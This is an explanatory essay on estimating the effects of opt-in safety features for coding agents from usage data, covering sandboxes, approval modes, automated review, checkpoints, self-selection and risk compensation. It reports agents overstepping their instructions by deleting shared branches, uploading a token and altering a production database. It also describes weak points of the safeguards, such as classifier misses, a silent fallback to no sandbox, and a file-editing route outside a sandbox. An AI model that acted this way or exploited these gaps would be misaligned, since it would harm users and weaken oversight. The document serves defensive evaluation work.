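# Self-selection into opt-in AI agent safety features, and how to estimate their effects from usage data

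## Opt-in agent safeguards and the records of their use

Self-selection occurs when people sort themselves into the groups that an analyst later compares. It can arise whenever an AI agent has a safety feature that users must choose to turn on. Users who turn it on may be more cautious or more expert than the rest, or may give the agent more dangerous work, and any of these differences would change their accident rate even if the feature did nothing. Estimating the feature's effect from usage data is therefore a causal inference problem, and the first step is to establish what the feature does and what the data record.

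An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model proposes an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. On a programmer's computer, the tools read and edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and fetch web pages. If the agent can access the user's credentials, it can also push code to a shared repository, reconfigure cloud servers or post to outside services. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two such agents, and both companies document their agents' safeguards in detail.

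Many of an agent's mistakes are easy to undo. A bad edit to a file can be reversed quickly if a version control tool such as git has kept the earlier versions. Other mistakes are permanent, such as deleting a database that has no backup. Posting a password to a public page is also permanent in practice, since a stranger may copy it before anyone takes it down. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents from the company's internal log: an agent deleted remote git branches after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another attempted changes to a live production database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning that the model took initiative the user had not intended. Agents can also make honest mistakes about how far an action reaches, or be hijacked by instructions planted in a file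 or web page, which is called prompt injection.

A safeguard is a product feature meant to prevent or undo harmful actions like these. It is opt-in if it stays off until the user turns it on, and default-on if it is on until the user turns it off. Users who have turned on a safeguard are its adopters.

### The main kinds of safeguard

The simplest safeguard is approval of each action. In Claude Code's Manual mode, according to Anthropic's guide to permission modes, the agent waits for the user's approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Approval can stop any kind of harm, even one that no rule covers, if the user reads and understands the command. But checking every prompt takes attention, and Haugland (2026), writing for the code editor Cursor in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, describes users who inspect prompts less carefully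 as the number of prompts grows, especially when they run several agents at once. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of individual permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. The contrast suggests inattention but doesn't prove it, because most commands are harmless and people reject plans for reasons of taste as well as safety.

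A sandbox limits what a command can touch. The operating system enforces the limits on files and network addresses, so they hold whether the model makes a mistake or an attacker hijacks it. Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs both kinds of limit, because an agent with open network access could send out secret keys, and one with unrestricted file access could change files to gain network access. Commands can still do damage within these limits. For example, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can delete the working directory and, by default, read files that hold credentials. Zed, the maker of another code editor, warns that its sandbox covers the agent's terminal and fetch tools but not its file-editing tool, so a hijacked agent could plant a script that runs later, when the user builds the project in an ordinary terminal.

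Sandboxes take time to set up and occasionally break tools. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, Linux users need to install two packages, native Windows is not supported, and some programs cannot run inside the sandbox at all. But users get fewer interruptions. Haugland reports that Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Someone may well turn on a sandbox for speed, with little thought about safety.

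In automated review, a second model decides whether to approve the agent's actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, reads and most edits inside the working directory go ahead without review, and a classifier checks nearly everything else. By default it blocks actions such as production deployments, mass deletion in cloud storage and force pushes, which overwrite the history of a shared repository. When Anthropic tested an early version, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls and let through about nine of 52 real overeager actions (17%). Anthropic has since changed the underlying model. Each check adds a short delay, some accounts are charged for the extra usage, and the classifier occasionally blocks a safe command. Codex has a narrower counterpart, which OpenAI turns on for its own staff. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes it as "a reviewer swap,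 not a permission grant", meaning that the sandbox stays the same and the second model reviews only requests that would otherwise have gone to the user.

Checkpoints let users undo an agent's changes. Claude Code saves the state of the code before each user prompt, and the user can easily rewind to it later. Rewinding undoes edits that the agent made with its file-editing tools. Anthropic acknowledges that it does not restore files that a shell command changed or deleted, or undo most edits by subagents (helper agents that the main one starts). Checkpoints also cannot recall data that has left the machine.

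Read-only and planning modes prevent the agent from changing anything until the user allows it. While active, they prevent nearly all damage to files, but the agent can't carry out the work either, so users switch to another mode. When a Claude Code user approves a plan, the session switches to auto mode or to manual approval of edits. Any harm from a bad plan is then recorded under the mode in which the agent carried it out.

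The table lists the default settings. Those for Codex come from the May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and may have changed since. Those for the permission modes in Anthropic's Claude Code date from November 2026, and users still had to enable its sandbox themselves in July. The only example of opt-in checkpoints comes from *Checkpointing*, by Kiro, Amazon's coding agent.

| Safeguard | On by default | Off until the user turns it on |
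|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Codex, for edits outside the workspace and for network access | Claude Code's Manual mode, in interactive sessions; Codex's stricter policy of asking about all but known-safe reads |
| Sandbox | Codex, with network access off; Zed, from release 1.14 | Claude Code |
| Automated review | Claude Code's auto mode, in interactive sessions | Codex's auto-review |
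| Checkpoints | Claude Code | Kiro's command-line tool, as an experimental feature |
| Read-only or planning mode | Codex, in some folders until the user marks them as trusted | Claude Code's plan mode; Codex elsewhere |

### Why the modes do not form a ladder

An analyst cannot rank mode names on a single scale from lax to strict, because the settings control different things. Permission modes determine whether an action runs and who has to approve it first, while the sandbox determines what the action can reach. A user can turn off every prompt inside a tight sandbox, or approve each command by hand with no sandbox. Which of these is safer depends on the harm. The sandbox would probably block an upload of secret keys to an unknown server but allow the deletion of the whole project folder. An alert user approving each command might catch both.

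Claude Code's auto mode removes most prompts but adds a check on each risky action, so users may switch to it from either a looser or a stricter way of working. Claude Code also has a bypass mode, which skips nearly all prompts and checks, and Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started in it. Anthropic regards auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had been using bypass mode, but concedes that it is "arguably a regression" for someone who had been carefully approving every action. A record that shows only the current mode doesn't distinguish between these two switches, although one may increase protection and the other reduce it.

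The label "Manual" covers a similar mixture. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves certain shell commands in advance, and many of those rules were so broad that Anthropic treats them as equivalent to allowing any command. Claude Code suspends these broad rules when it enters auto mode. A user with such a rule rarely saw prompts in Manual, so switching to auto mode adds a check on commands that previously ran without one.

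Whether a user's mode reflects a deliberate choice also depends on when the data was recorded. Auto mode began as a research preview, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* instructed developers to start the program with a special flag and then select the mode, so anyone using it then had deliberately chosen it. Anthropic made auto mode the default later in 2026. After that, a user in auto mode may never have opened the settings, while users in Manual had chosen that mode.

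### What telemetry records and what it misses

Telemetry means the usage records that a product sends to its maker. Anthropic keeps its own telemetry separate from the records that a customer organisation can export for monitoring. The public field lists describe the exported records, so they show what such a product can log, which may differ from what its maker logs.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code records the tool's name for each permission decision, whether the answer was accept or reject, and whether it came from a setting, an installed script or the user. The user's one-off and standing approvals have separate codes. An organisation can also switch on detailed traces that measure how long the agent waited for permission. The waiting time is a crude test of attention, since nobody can read a long command in half a second. *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) lists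 similar records for Codex. One record per session gives the approval policy and sandbox mode, and later records show whether each tool call was approved, denied or aborted, how long the tool ran and whether it succeeded. If the user changes the policy during the session, the first record still shows the old one.

A user's recorded setting can also differ from the protection the user actually has. If Claude Code's sandbox cannot start, for example because a package is missing, the program by default shows a warning and runs commands unsandboxed. An analyst who classifies users by the setting alone will count those affected as protected.

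Counting each blocked action as a harm avoided can overstate a safeguard's benefit, because harmless actions vastly outnumber dangerous ones and some are blocked by mistake. At the error rates from Anthropic's early test, most blocked actions are harmless whenever fewer than about one action in 200 is dangerous. Rewinds are an unreliable sign of trouble because people also rewind to try a different approach, which Anthropic recommends as an ordinary use of checkpoints. The agent's records may also miss repairs that a user makes with git in another window.

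The largest gaps in the records concern harm. Suppose a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning the copies on her own machine, and the agent deletes the shared ones. The log shows that a delete command was approved and ran successfully. Her prompt may not have stated what she meant, and even if it did, both Claude Code and Codex omit prompt text from these records by default. The log also doesn't record the value of what she lost, and the same command can delete a scratch folder or the only copy of a year's work. Some harm appears long after the session ends, such as when a thief uses a leaked key weeks later. Users who turn telemetry off are missing from the data altogether, and that choice is probably related to how cautious they are.

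### Changed behaviour and self-selected users

A safeguard can also lead its user to take more risks because she feels protected, which is called risk compensation. A user who knows that she can rewind may hand the agent a migration she would otherwise have done herself, or may stop reading its edits before accepting them. If the migration runs through shell commands, the rewind will not restore what it breaks, so the extra risk can exceed the extra protection. Delegating more is a large part of why people want safeguards, and a user may reasonably accept a few more mishaps in return for much more finished work. An adopter's accident record therefore reflects both the feature and her response to it.

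Self-selection happens when users decide whether to turn a safeguard on, before any risk compensation can begin, and the traits that influence this decision also affect the risk of harm. A Linux user who installs two packages to get a sandbox has some technical skill and a reason to make the effort. He might be careful by temperament, and would have had few accidents anyway, or he might plan to leave the agent running overnight with access to company servers, and would have had more. Experience also matters. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users let the agent run on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that users grant it more autonomy as they gain experience. Users who still approve actions by hand will therefore tend to include more beginners, who may make more mistakes but may also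 attempt less. Because the people who choose a safeguard are not a random sample of users, their harm rate would differ from everyone else's even if the safeguard had no effect.

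## Deciding which effect to estimate

The effect of a safeguard on a user is the difference between what would happen to her in a given month with the safeguard and what would happen in the same month without it. Statisticians call these two results her potential outcomes. A sandbox prevents a loss if she would lose a database without it and keep the database with it, but makes no difference to her if she would lose the database either way. Only one of the two outcomes happens, so we could not measure the effect on a single user even with perfect telemetry.

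In standard notation, Y(1) is a user's outcome with the feature, Y(0) is her outcome without it, and the effect is Y(1) − Y(0). Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, apply this notation to a feature similar to an opt-in safeguard, a Windows feature that Microsoft switched on for a random set of devices while other users could turn it on themselves. An analyst can estimate the average effect by comparing users with and without the feature, provided the two groups are otherwise alike. Random assignment makes the groups alike except for chance differences, but letting users choose generally does not. Imbens (2014) writes in *Instrumental Variables* that economists start by assuming that people who choose a treatment do so because they "are different to begin with".

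People who differ in this way may also respond differently to the same safeguard, in which case the average effect depends on which users the analyst includes.

### An invented population

The figures in this table are invented. They show how many users per 1,000 suffer at least one serious unintended loss in a month while using an agent with a single opt-in safeguard. Always-takers use the safeguard whatever the default is. Passive users keep the default setting. Never-takers don't use the safeguard, and switch it off if it is on by default.

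| Invented group | Share of users | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Effect | With the safeguard, behaviour unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | 20% | 40 | 24 | −16 | 16 |
| Passive users | 65% | 10 | 5 | −5 | 4 |
| Never-takers | 15% | 30 | 15 | −15 | 12 |
| All users | 100% | 19 | 10.3 | −8.7 | 7.6 |

The last column shows what losses would be if users got the protection but chose tasks and checked the agent's work as before. Actual losses with the safeguard are higher in every group because protected users take more risks, which is called risk compensation. Among always-takers, the protection alone would prevent 24 losses per 1,000 users, but riskier behaviour adds eight back. The effects in the table include this change in behaviour because shipping the safeguard also causes it.

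### Four effects and the decisions they inform

While the safeguard is opt-in, the always-takers are the only adopters, so the effect on adopters (the average treatment effect on the treated) is −16 per 1,000. A company needs this figure when deciding whether to keep the feature, because removing the feature would raise adopters' losses from 24 to 40 per 1,000 and leave everyone else's unchanged.

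Making the safeguard the default would change nothing for always-takers, who already have it, or for never-takers, who would switch it off. The passive users are the compliers, who have the safeguard only if a default or nudge leads them to it. The average effect on compliers, called the local average treatment effect, is −5.

Suppose the company tests the new default on a random half of its users. The intention-to-treat effect is the difference in average outcomes between the two halves, whether or not users end up using the safeguard. Only 65% of users respond to the default, so the intention-to-treat effect is 0.65 × (−5) = −3.25 per 1,000. This assumes that the new default doesn't change outcomes for always-takers and never-takers, as it might if the company announced it and the announcement made them more careful.

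A company forecasting total losses under a new default wants the intention-to-treat effect, since the real default will also reach people who switch the safeguard off. Analysts often treat this effect as a flawed estimate of a different one. Zhao, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Experimentation When You Can't Experiment*, describe it as a potentially diluted estimate of the average effect. Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026), in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, object to the common complaint that it is "biased", because it correctly measures the effect of assignment.

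The average effect compares every user having the safeguard with nobody having it:

0.20 × (−16) + 0.65 × (−5) + 0.15 × (−15) = −8.7

That is the right figure for choosing between a compulsory safeguard and none. But a company that already offers the safeguard as an option already gets the benefit among adopters. Making it compulsory would add only the effect on current non-adopters, which is −6.9 per 1,000 of them, or −5.5 per 1,000 users overall. *Introducing the CP-plot for Causal Inference with Observational Studies* (2026) explains that the average effect is the mean of the effects on adopters and non-adopters, weighted by the groups' shares, so it must lie between the two. Here that gives 0.20 × (−16) + 0.80 × (−6.875), which is again −8.7.

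| Decision (invented figures) | Users whose outcome changes | Effect per 1,000 of them | Change per 1,000 of all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the opt-in safeguard rather than remove it | Always-takers | −16 | −3.2 |
| Promote it | Those whom the promotion persuades | Depends on who they are | Depends on how many they are |
| Make it the default rather than opt-in | Passive users | −5 | −3.25 |
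| Make it compulsory rather than opt-in | Passive users and never-takers | −6.9 | −5.5 |
| Make it compulsory rather than remove it | Everyone | −8.7 | −8.7 |

Using the wrong row can lead to bad decisions. A product manager who applied the adopters' −16 to the passive users would expect the new default to prevent 10.4 losses per 1,000 users, more than three times the true 3.25. Someone who applied the −5 to adopters would underestimate how much the feature protects the people with the most to lose. The naive comparison of adopters with non-adopters doesn't measure any of these effects, because it also includes the difference in the two groups' underlying risk.

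The effect of promoting a safeguard depends on the campaign, because each campaign has its own compliers, the people it persuades to adopt the safeguard. A reminder inside the product might persuade people who read reminders, while a discount might persuade people who watch their spending. Zhao and colleagues simulate a service with six membership levels. Results would be best if everyone joined the first level, but encouraging people to join the sixth works best because users don't always choose the level that the service suggests. Similarly, if a company offers several safeguards, the one that would prevent the most losses if everyone used it may not be the one most worth promoting.

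Some epidemiologists doubt that complier effects are much use for decisions. *Think Globally, Act Globally* (2014) argues that nobody knows who the compliers are, or therefore who a policy based on their effect should apply to. Hernán and colleagues make a similar objection. The invented population has this problem too. In the records, passive users look like never-takers under opt-in, when neither group has the safeguard on, and like always-takers under default-on, when both do.

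The objection is weak when the company plans to introduce the same default that it tested, because changing the default for everyone affects only the passive users, and the company does not need to identify them. The objection is much stronger when the company applies the result to a different policy. A default experiment would reveal nothing about the never-takers' −15, which matters a great deal if the safeguard becomes compulsory. Imbens's own advice, quoted in *Bridging Methodologies* (2024), is to report the complier effect and, separately, any estimate for the whole population with the extra assumptions it needs. That seems right for safeguards too.

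### Users, sessions or actions

An analyst also has to decide what to count. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts sessions, turns and tool calls. In Claude Code, the share of sessions on full automatic approval passes 40% by a user's 750th session, and interruptions rise with experience from 5% to around 9% of turns. On Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build agents on its models, 80% of tool calls come from agents that appear to have at least one safeguard. The share of agents with a safeguard could differ, because Anthropic sampled by call, which it acknowledges over-represents long workflows with many calls.

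For a setting that people choose, the user is usually the safest unit of analysis, because the safeguard may also affect sessions in which it is off. Someone who stops reading the agent's edits inside a sandbox may stop reading them elsewhere. Chen, Liu and Xu (2018), in *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments*, explain that LinkedIn's experimenters prefer to analyse users for a similar reason. Once a user has encountered the feature under test, the experimenters count all her activity in the period, including on days when she did not encounter it.

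Changing the unit of analysis can reverse a finding when users switch modes between sessions. Suppose the company withholds the safeguard from a random half of 2,000 of the invented always-takers. Each user runs 20 sessions a month, five of them on dangerous work, and nobody has more than one loss. Users with access turn the safeguard on only for dangerous sessions. Among the 1,000 users without access, 32 have a loss in a dangerous session and eight in a routine one. Among the 1,000 with access, the figures are 16 and eight.

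Access to the safeguard cuts losses from 40 to 24 per 1,000 users. But if an analyst pools all 40,000 sessions and compares those with the safeguard on to those with it off, the safeguard appears to more than double the risk, even though the users and losses are the same. The 5,000 protected sessions contain 16 losses, or 3.2 per 1,000, and the 35,000 unprotected sessions contain 48, or about 1.4 per 1,000. This happens because users chose to protect the dangerous sessions, so randomisation made the two groups of users alike but not the two groups of sessions.

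Counting sessions is fine if the analyst keeps the groups as the company assigned them, which gives 1.2 losses per 1,000 sessions with access and 2.0 without. The opposite error can also occur. If a sandbox breaks deployment tools, users may switch it off for the most dangerous work, which would make the sandbox look more protective than it is.

Business customers often restrict the choice of unit. An administrator may set the safeguard for a whole organisation, and *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) notes that experiments on such products typically need to randomise accounts or contracts, because users under one contract must have the same features. The analyst can still measure outcomes per user. However, *Applying the Delta method in metric analytics* (2018) explains that she cannot randomise by a finer unit than the one she analyses. If she randomised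 sessions but analysed users, most users would belong to both groups.

Sessions from the same person also resemble one another, so a thousand sessions from ten people carry less information than a thousand from different people. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, accounts for this in a regression by clustering the errors by user.

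### What counts as having the safeguard

"Having" a sandbox could mean that the product offers it, that the user has enabled it, that it is active in the current session, or that the user knows it is active. Each meaning gives a different effect to estimate. The effect of offering the sandbox is the relevant one for deciding whether to release or withdraw it. The effect of the sandbox being active matters more to an engineer who wants to know if it works. A sandbox can be enabled but inactive, as when Claude Code's sandbox fails to start.

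Whether users know a safeguard is on matters because of risk compensation, in which people who feel protected may take more risks. If a company turns on a sandbox without telling users, they get the protection but have no reason to behave differently until they notice. A user who wrongly believes her sandbox is running may take the extra risks with none of the protection. Young and Dillon define treatment as having the feature enabled, which is sensible for studying how a device performs. For a safeguard, the same definition could combine people who turned it on deliberately with people who don't know it is on.

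The definition should also cover legitimate exceptions. Hernán and colleagues give the example of a drug trial in which one patient stops treatment because of serious side effects and another because he dislikes his doctor. If the protocol tells patients to stop when side effects are serious, only the first has followed it. Similarly, a user who turns off the sandbox to run an incompatible program has departed from "always use the sandbox" but not from "use the sandbox except where a program cannot run in it". The second policy is more realistic to evaluate, at least for a sandbox that breaks some tools.

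### Which outcome, and over what period

Most people care mainly about serious losses, but these are rare and often missing from telemetry. Under opt-in, only 15.8 of every 1,000 invented users have one in a month. An analyst may therefore prefer to measure behaviour that shows up more often, such as how dangerous the delegated tasks are or how carefully users check the agent's work. These measures can reveal risk compensation, but not how much harm followed. Transcripts have a similar limit. In its study of expertise, Anthropic had a model judge from each transcript whether the session succeeded, and the company states that it did not observe users' real-world outcomes.

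A single behavioural measure can mislead too. Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions by hand, but they also interrupt the agent more often. An analyst who recorded only approvals might conclude that these users were careless. Anthropic interprets the pattern as a change in how they supervise the agent, but allows that harder tasks may explain some of the interruptions.

Another problem with rates per task is that a safeguard can change how many tasks people delegate. If a user delegates twice as many tasks in a month and has the same number of losses, her losses per task halve but her monthly losses stay the same. Monthly losses are the better measure of total harm, while losses per task are more useful for judging whether the extra work was worth the risk.

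Follow-up must be long enough for the harm to appear. One month is probably enough to catch a deleted project, but not every misuse of a leaked key. Some users will also leave the product before follow-up ends. Hernán and colleagues discuss the medical equivalent, in which a patient dies of something else before the disease under study can appear, and insist that researchers specify how to treat such cases when they define the effect. If a compulsory sandbox drove away the users with the most dangerous work, recorded losses would fall even if the sandbox prevented nothing, and those users might have the same accidents with another company's agent.

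## How users who turn safeguards on differ from those who do not

In the invented population, adopters are riskier than other users. Without the safeguard, they would suffer 40 serious losses per 1,000 users a month, compared with an average of 13.75 for everyone else. In real populations, there are good arguments that risk appetite, expertise and the type of work users delegate could each make adopters either riskier or safer than other users, and most of the evidence is indirect. Some people also adopt because they have just had an accident, or because an administrator decided for them.

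### Risk appetite

Cautious and careless people both have reasons to turn on a safeguard. *New Safety Technologies and Vehicle Safety* (Hoy, Huang and colleagues, 2023) models how drivers choose safety features for their cars. In the model, each driver tries to minimize the sum of the expected loss from accidents (the chance of one multiplied by how bad it would be), the effort of driving carefully, and the price of the features. Drivers who particularly dread accidents drive more carefully and also buy more safety features, so they are safer than other drivers even before the features have any effect. Drivers who find care burdensome are riskier to begin with because they drive less carefully, and they also have a strong reason to buy features because they have more accidents to prevent or soften.

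Some agent users seem to want safeguards so they can check each action, and others so they can supervise less. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 22.4% refused to give blanket permission and preferred the agent to ask each time. One respondent instead wanted to confine agents to selected folders and tools to avoid having to pay constant attention.

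These two types may prefer different safeguards. A sandbox works whether or not the user is watching, so it suits someone who would rather not watch, while manual approval does little for someone who doesn't read the prompts. Hoy and colleagues similarly distinguish features that replace care, such as a lane departure warning that lets a tired driver relax, from features that are more useful to careful people, as better brakes might be to an alert driver. If the same is true of agent safeguards, sandbox users could be riskier than average and users of strict approval safer than average, even in the same product.

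Economists have tested these ideas on airbags, which some American drivers chose before the government required them in new cars. Peterson and Hoffer (1994), in *The Impact of Airbag Adoption*, found from insurance data for the 1989–1991 model years that injury and collision losses never improved, and usually worsened significantly, after a model gained an airbag. Since an airbag doesn't by itself make a collision more likely, either riskier drivers were buying these cars or drivers were taking more risks in them.

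Peterson, Hoffer and Millner (1995), in *Are Drivers of Air-Bag-Equipped Cars More Aggressive?*, favoured the second explanation because the rise in injury claims did not appear to shrink over time. If airbags had attracted unusually risky buyers, the gap would presumably have narrowed as more ordinary drivers bought them. They also found more aggressive driving in airbag-equipped cars in Virginia police reports. According to Reason's *Nanny State* (1996), those reports covered fatal accidents, so they exclude drivers of airbag-equipped cars who had no fatal crash.

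Hoffer returned to the question with Harless in *Testing for Offsetting Behavior and Adverse Recruitment Among Drivers of Airbag-Equipped Vehicles* (2003). They used data on fatal accidents that included each driver's previous record, which can show whether a driver was already risky. "Adverse recruitment" is their term for risky drivers choosing safer cars. They found another possible reason for the rise in claims. The share of new cars in daily rental service more than doubled while airbags were spreading, and rental drivers were much more likely than others to commit serious driving offences. Rental drivers don't usually choose a car for its airbag, so the rise in claims may have had little to do with the preferences of people who buy airbags.

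Studies of individual drivers suggest that airbag buyers were, if anything, slightly safer than other drivers. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996. Married and college-educated drivers were more likely to have airbags, but drivers with common signs of high risk, such as traffic violations, were not. The researchers conclude that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to buy airbags, though they acknowledge that there is no agreed way to identify such drivers. They found no significant effect of airbags on collisions or injuries, and attribute this to riskier driving. But they estimated that airbags reduced injuries by about 20%, with a standard error of 25 percentage points, which is too imprecise to rule out either a large benefit or none.

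The Taiwanese insurance data that Hoy and colleagues analysed contain about 2.4 million observations from 2011 and 2012, including a score based on each driver's past claims. Drivers with high-quality airbags or brakes had slightly better scores than other drivers, and SUV drivers had slightly worse ones. The correlation between airbags and a bad record was only −0.004, which a study of ordinary size would have missed. The comparison does not isolate risk before adoption, because many of the cars were more than four years old and their owners could have built up their records while driving them.

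The car studies' methods are more useful to an analyst of agents than their findings, because people can end up with the safeguards for different reasons. A car buyer often gets an airbag as part of a newer car, whereas someone who turns on a sandbox may mainly want fewer interruptions.

Telemetry includes some measures of risk appetite. By June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's command-line users had written rules approving shell commands in advance. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point either used bypass mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. An analyst can check whether each user did any of this before adopting the safeguard, but it doesn't prove recklessness, since some of these users may have been working on a disposable machine.

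These figures also show that some non-adopters in a study of a new safeguard would not be carefully approving each command. The 25% of interactive sessions that start in bypass mode are further evidence of this, though a few heavy users could account for much of that share.

### Expertise

Experts can recognise a dangerous command and often know how to recover from one. In Anthropic's June 2026 study of expertise, a model rated users' expertise from their transcripts. When something had clearly gone wrong in a session, experts achieved a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Novices abandoned 19% of their sessions of this kind, and everyone else abandoned 5–7%. If a safeguard takes skill to set up, its adopters will include more experts, who might have had fewer losses even without it.

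But experts also give the agent more to do. In the same study, an expert's prompt typically led to about 12 actions and a novice's to about five, and experts' prompts still led to more actions when Anthropic compared similar kinds of work. More actions per prompt mean more opportunities for an accident before the user next looks. An expert could therefore have a higher risk per month than a novice, despite a lower risk per action.

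Experienced users also approve less by hand. New users turn on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rises to over 40% by the 750th session. Anthropic interprets the rise mainly as growing trust, but notes that manual approval was the default at the time, so some people may have taken a while to change the setting.

Alternatively, the heaviest users may have been different from the start. Anthropic published the figures on 18 February 2026, and they cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. They might have been using automatic approval heavily in their first week, while people who preferred to check everything may never have run that many sessions. To tell the two explanations apart, an analyst would need to follow the same users from their first session onwards.

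Account age is a rough measure of expertise, which depends on the task. Anthropic's classifier would rate a senior engineer as a beginner when she asks her first question about an unfamiliar programming language. It uses transcripts, so an analyst whose telemetry omits prompt text can't reproduce it. Self-reports are also unreliable. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73% of respondents believed they fully understood what their agents did, although almost half of the interviewees had described partial understanding or none.

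Some of the most detailed adoption data are about an agent rather than a safeguard. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) examines which Microsoft engineers were the first to try Copilot CLI, a command-line agent from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, in the first four months of 2026. The table shows how the odds of trying it in a given week varied.

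| Characteristic of the engineer | Compared with | Difference in the odds of trying Copilot CLI |
|---|---|---|
| More than a quarter of the engineers under the same manager's manager had recently used it | None had | +216% |
| Used Copilot in a code editor on more than 60 days in the previous 13 weeks | No use | +83% |
| Direct manager had recently used it | Manager had not | +82% |
| Created two or more pull requests (proposed code changes) a week | None | +34% |
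| One grade above mid-level | Mid-level | +22% |
| In the two most junior grades | Mid-level | −13% and −14% |

Length of service made little difference to adoption, apart from a small increase among people in their first year. Colleagues' use was the strongest predictor, which makes it a possible instrument for adoption. However, Murphy-Hill et al. could not tell whether engineers copied their colleagues or similar engineers worked together.

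The people who try a tool can differ from those who keep using it. Engineers who had already used Copilot in their editors were more likely than other engineers to try the command-line version, but their odds of using it on at least five of the first 14 days were 12–15% lower. Similarly, an analyst studying safeguards has to choose between counting everyone who ever turned a sandbox on and counting only those who left it on, and the two groups may differ in risk.

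Engineers who adopt an agent early are not necessarily early to adopt its safeguards. Keen, busy engineers try an agent because they hope to get more done, and they may avoid a safeguard that slows them down. A safeguard's usage data also include only people who have adopted the agent, so those who leave the safeguard off are not typical engineers either.

### The work that users delegate

People whose agents can reach valuable systems have the most to gain from protection. If they turn safeguards on more often than others do, adopters will have a higher underlying risk, like the always-takers in the invented example. But people whose deployment tools don't work in a sandbox may never turn sandboxing on. Adopters would then look safer because their work was less risky to begin with.

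Among agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models, more complex tasks tend to get less human supervision. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. It suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users who grant agents more independence. However, complex tasks are not necessarily dangerous, and the companies that build these agents may set the level of supervision themselves.

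People also review permission prompts less carefully as a session goes on. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, without telling them what it was measuring, replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. About 17% of testers refused the command early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. Someone whose work generates hundreds of prompts is a less reliable reviewer and also has more reason to switch to a mode with fewer prompts. People who adopt automated review would then be riskier than average before they switched.

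In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents were more likely to grant a permission when the agent was in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Several interviewees also said they paid less attention inside a controlled environment.

Three kinds of user could truthfully give the answer about isolated environments. The first allows actions in a sandbox that she would otherwise refuse, which would be risk compensation. The other two had already decided to let the agent run freely and set up the sandbox for that purpose. Without a sandbox, one of them would have allowed the same actions, so the sandbox didn't change her behaviour and she was a high-risk user all along. The other would have done the task herself, so the sandbox did make her delegate more.

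People's greater care at work is just as hard to interpret. If people also turn safeguards on mainly at work, protected sessions will have fewer accidents partly because users are paying more attention, which is selection. But the same answer shows that people adjust their care to the stakes, so they may well relax when a safeguard lowers the stakes, which is risk compensation. The researchers didn't compare people who had turned on a particular safeguard with people who hadn't. They recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, and acknowledge that people with strong opinions about permissions may be over-represented.

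The mix of work also changes over time. In Anthropic's study of expertise, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while the share spent operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. If most adopters turned a safeguard on in April, comparing them with non-adopters from October would make this general shift look like a difference between the two groups. Comparing users in the same weeks avoids this problem.

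### Adoption after a loss

A user who has just lost a day's work has a clear reason to turn on checkpoints. She is probably somewhat riskier than average, since past accidents predict future ones. In the Taiwanese data, drivers with worse records were more likely to make a claim in a given year. But any accident is partly bad luck, and she is unlikely to be as unlucky the next month, so her losses will tend to fall after she turns on checkpoints even if the feature has no effect. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The loss may also make her more careful in ways unrelated to the feature.

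There is little direct evidence of how often agent users turn safeguards on after an accident. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. If other people's accidents can have this effect, a user's own presumably can too. Adoption after someone else's accident is harder to detect, because the accident does not appear in the adopter's own records. One sign would be a jump in adoptions across many unconnected users in the days after a widely reported incident.

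### An administrator's choice

In a business, the person who turns on a safeguard may never use the agent. Garner Health, a customer that Anthropic describes, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees through centrally managed settings. The employees had it because the company chose it, whatever their own caution or skill, so an estimate of auto mode's effects should account for how Garner Health differs from other companies.

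Users whose administrator turns a safeguard on may also be at either lower or higher risk than other users. A company with a strong security team may impose a sandbox and also keep good backups and restrict the credentials that agents can use, so its staff would have few serious losses even without the sandbox. Another company may impose one because its staff are taking risks. Gusto, another of Anthropic's customers, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing permission checks entirely.

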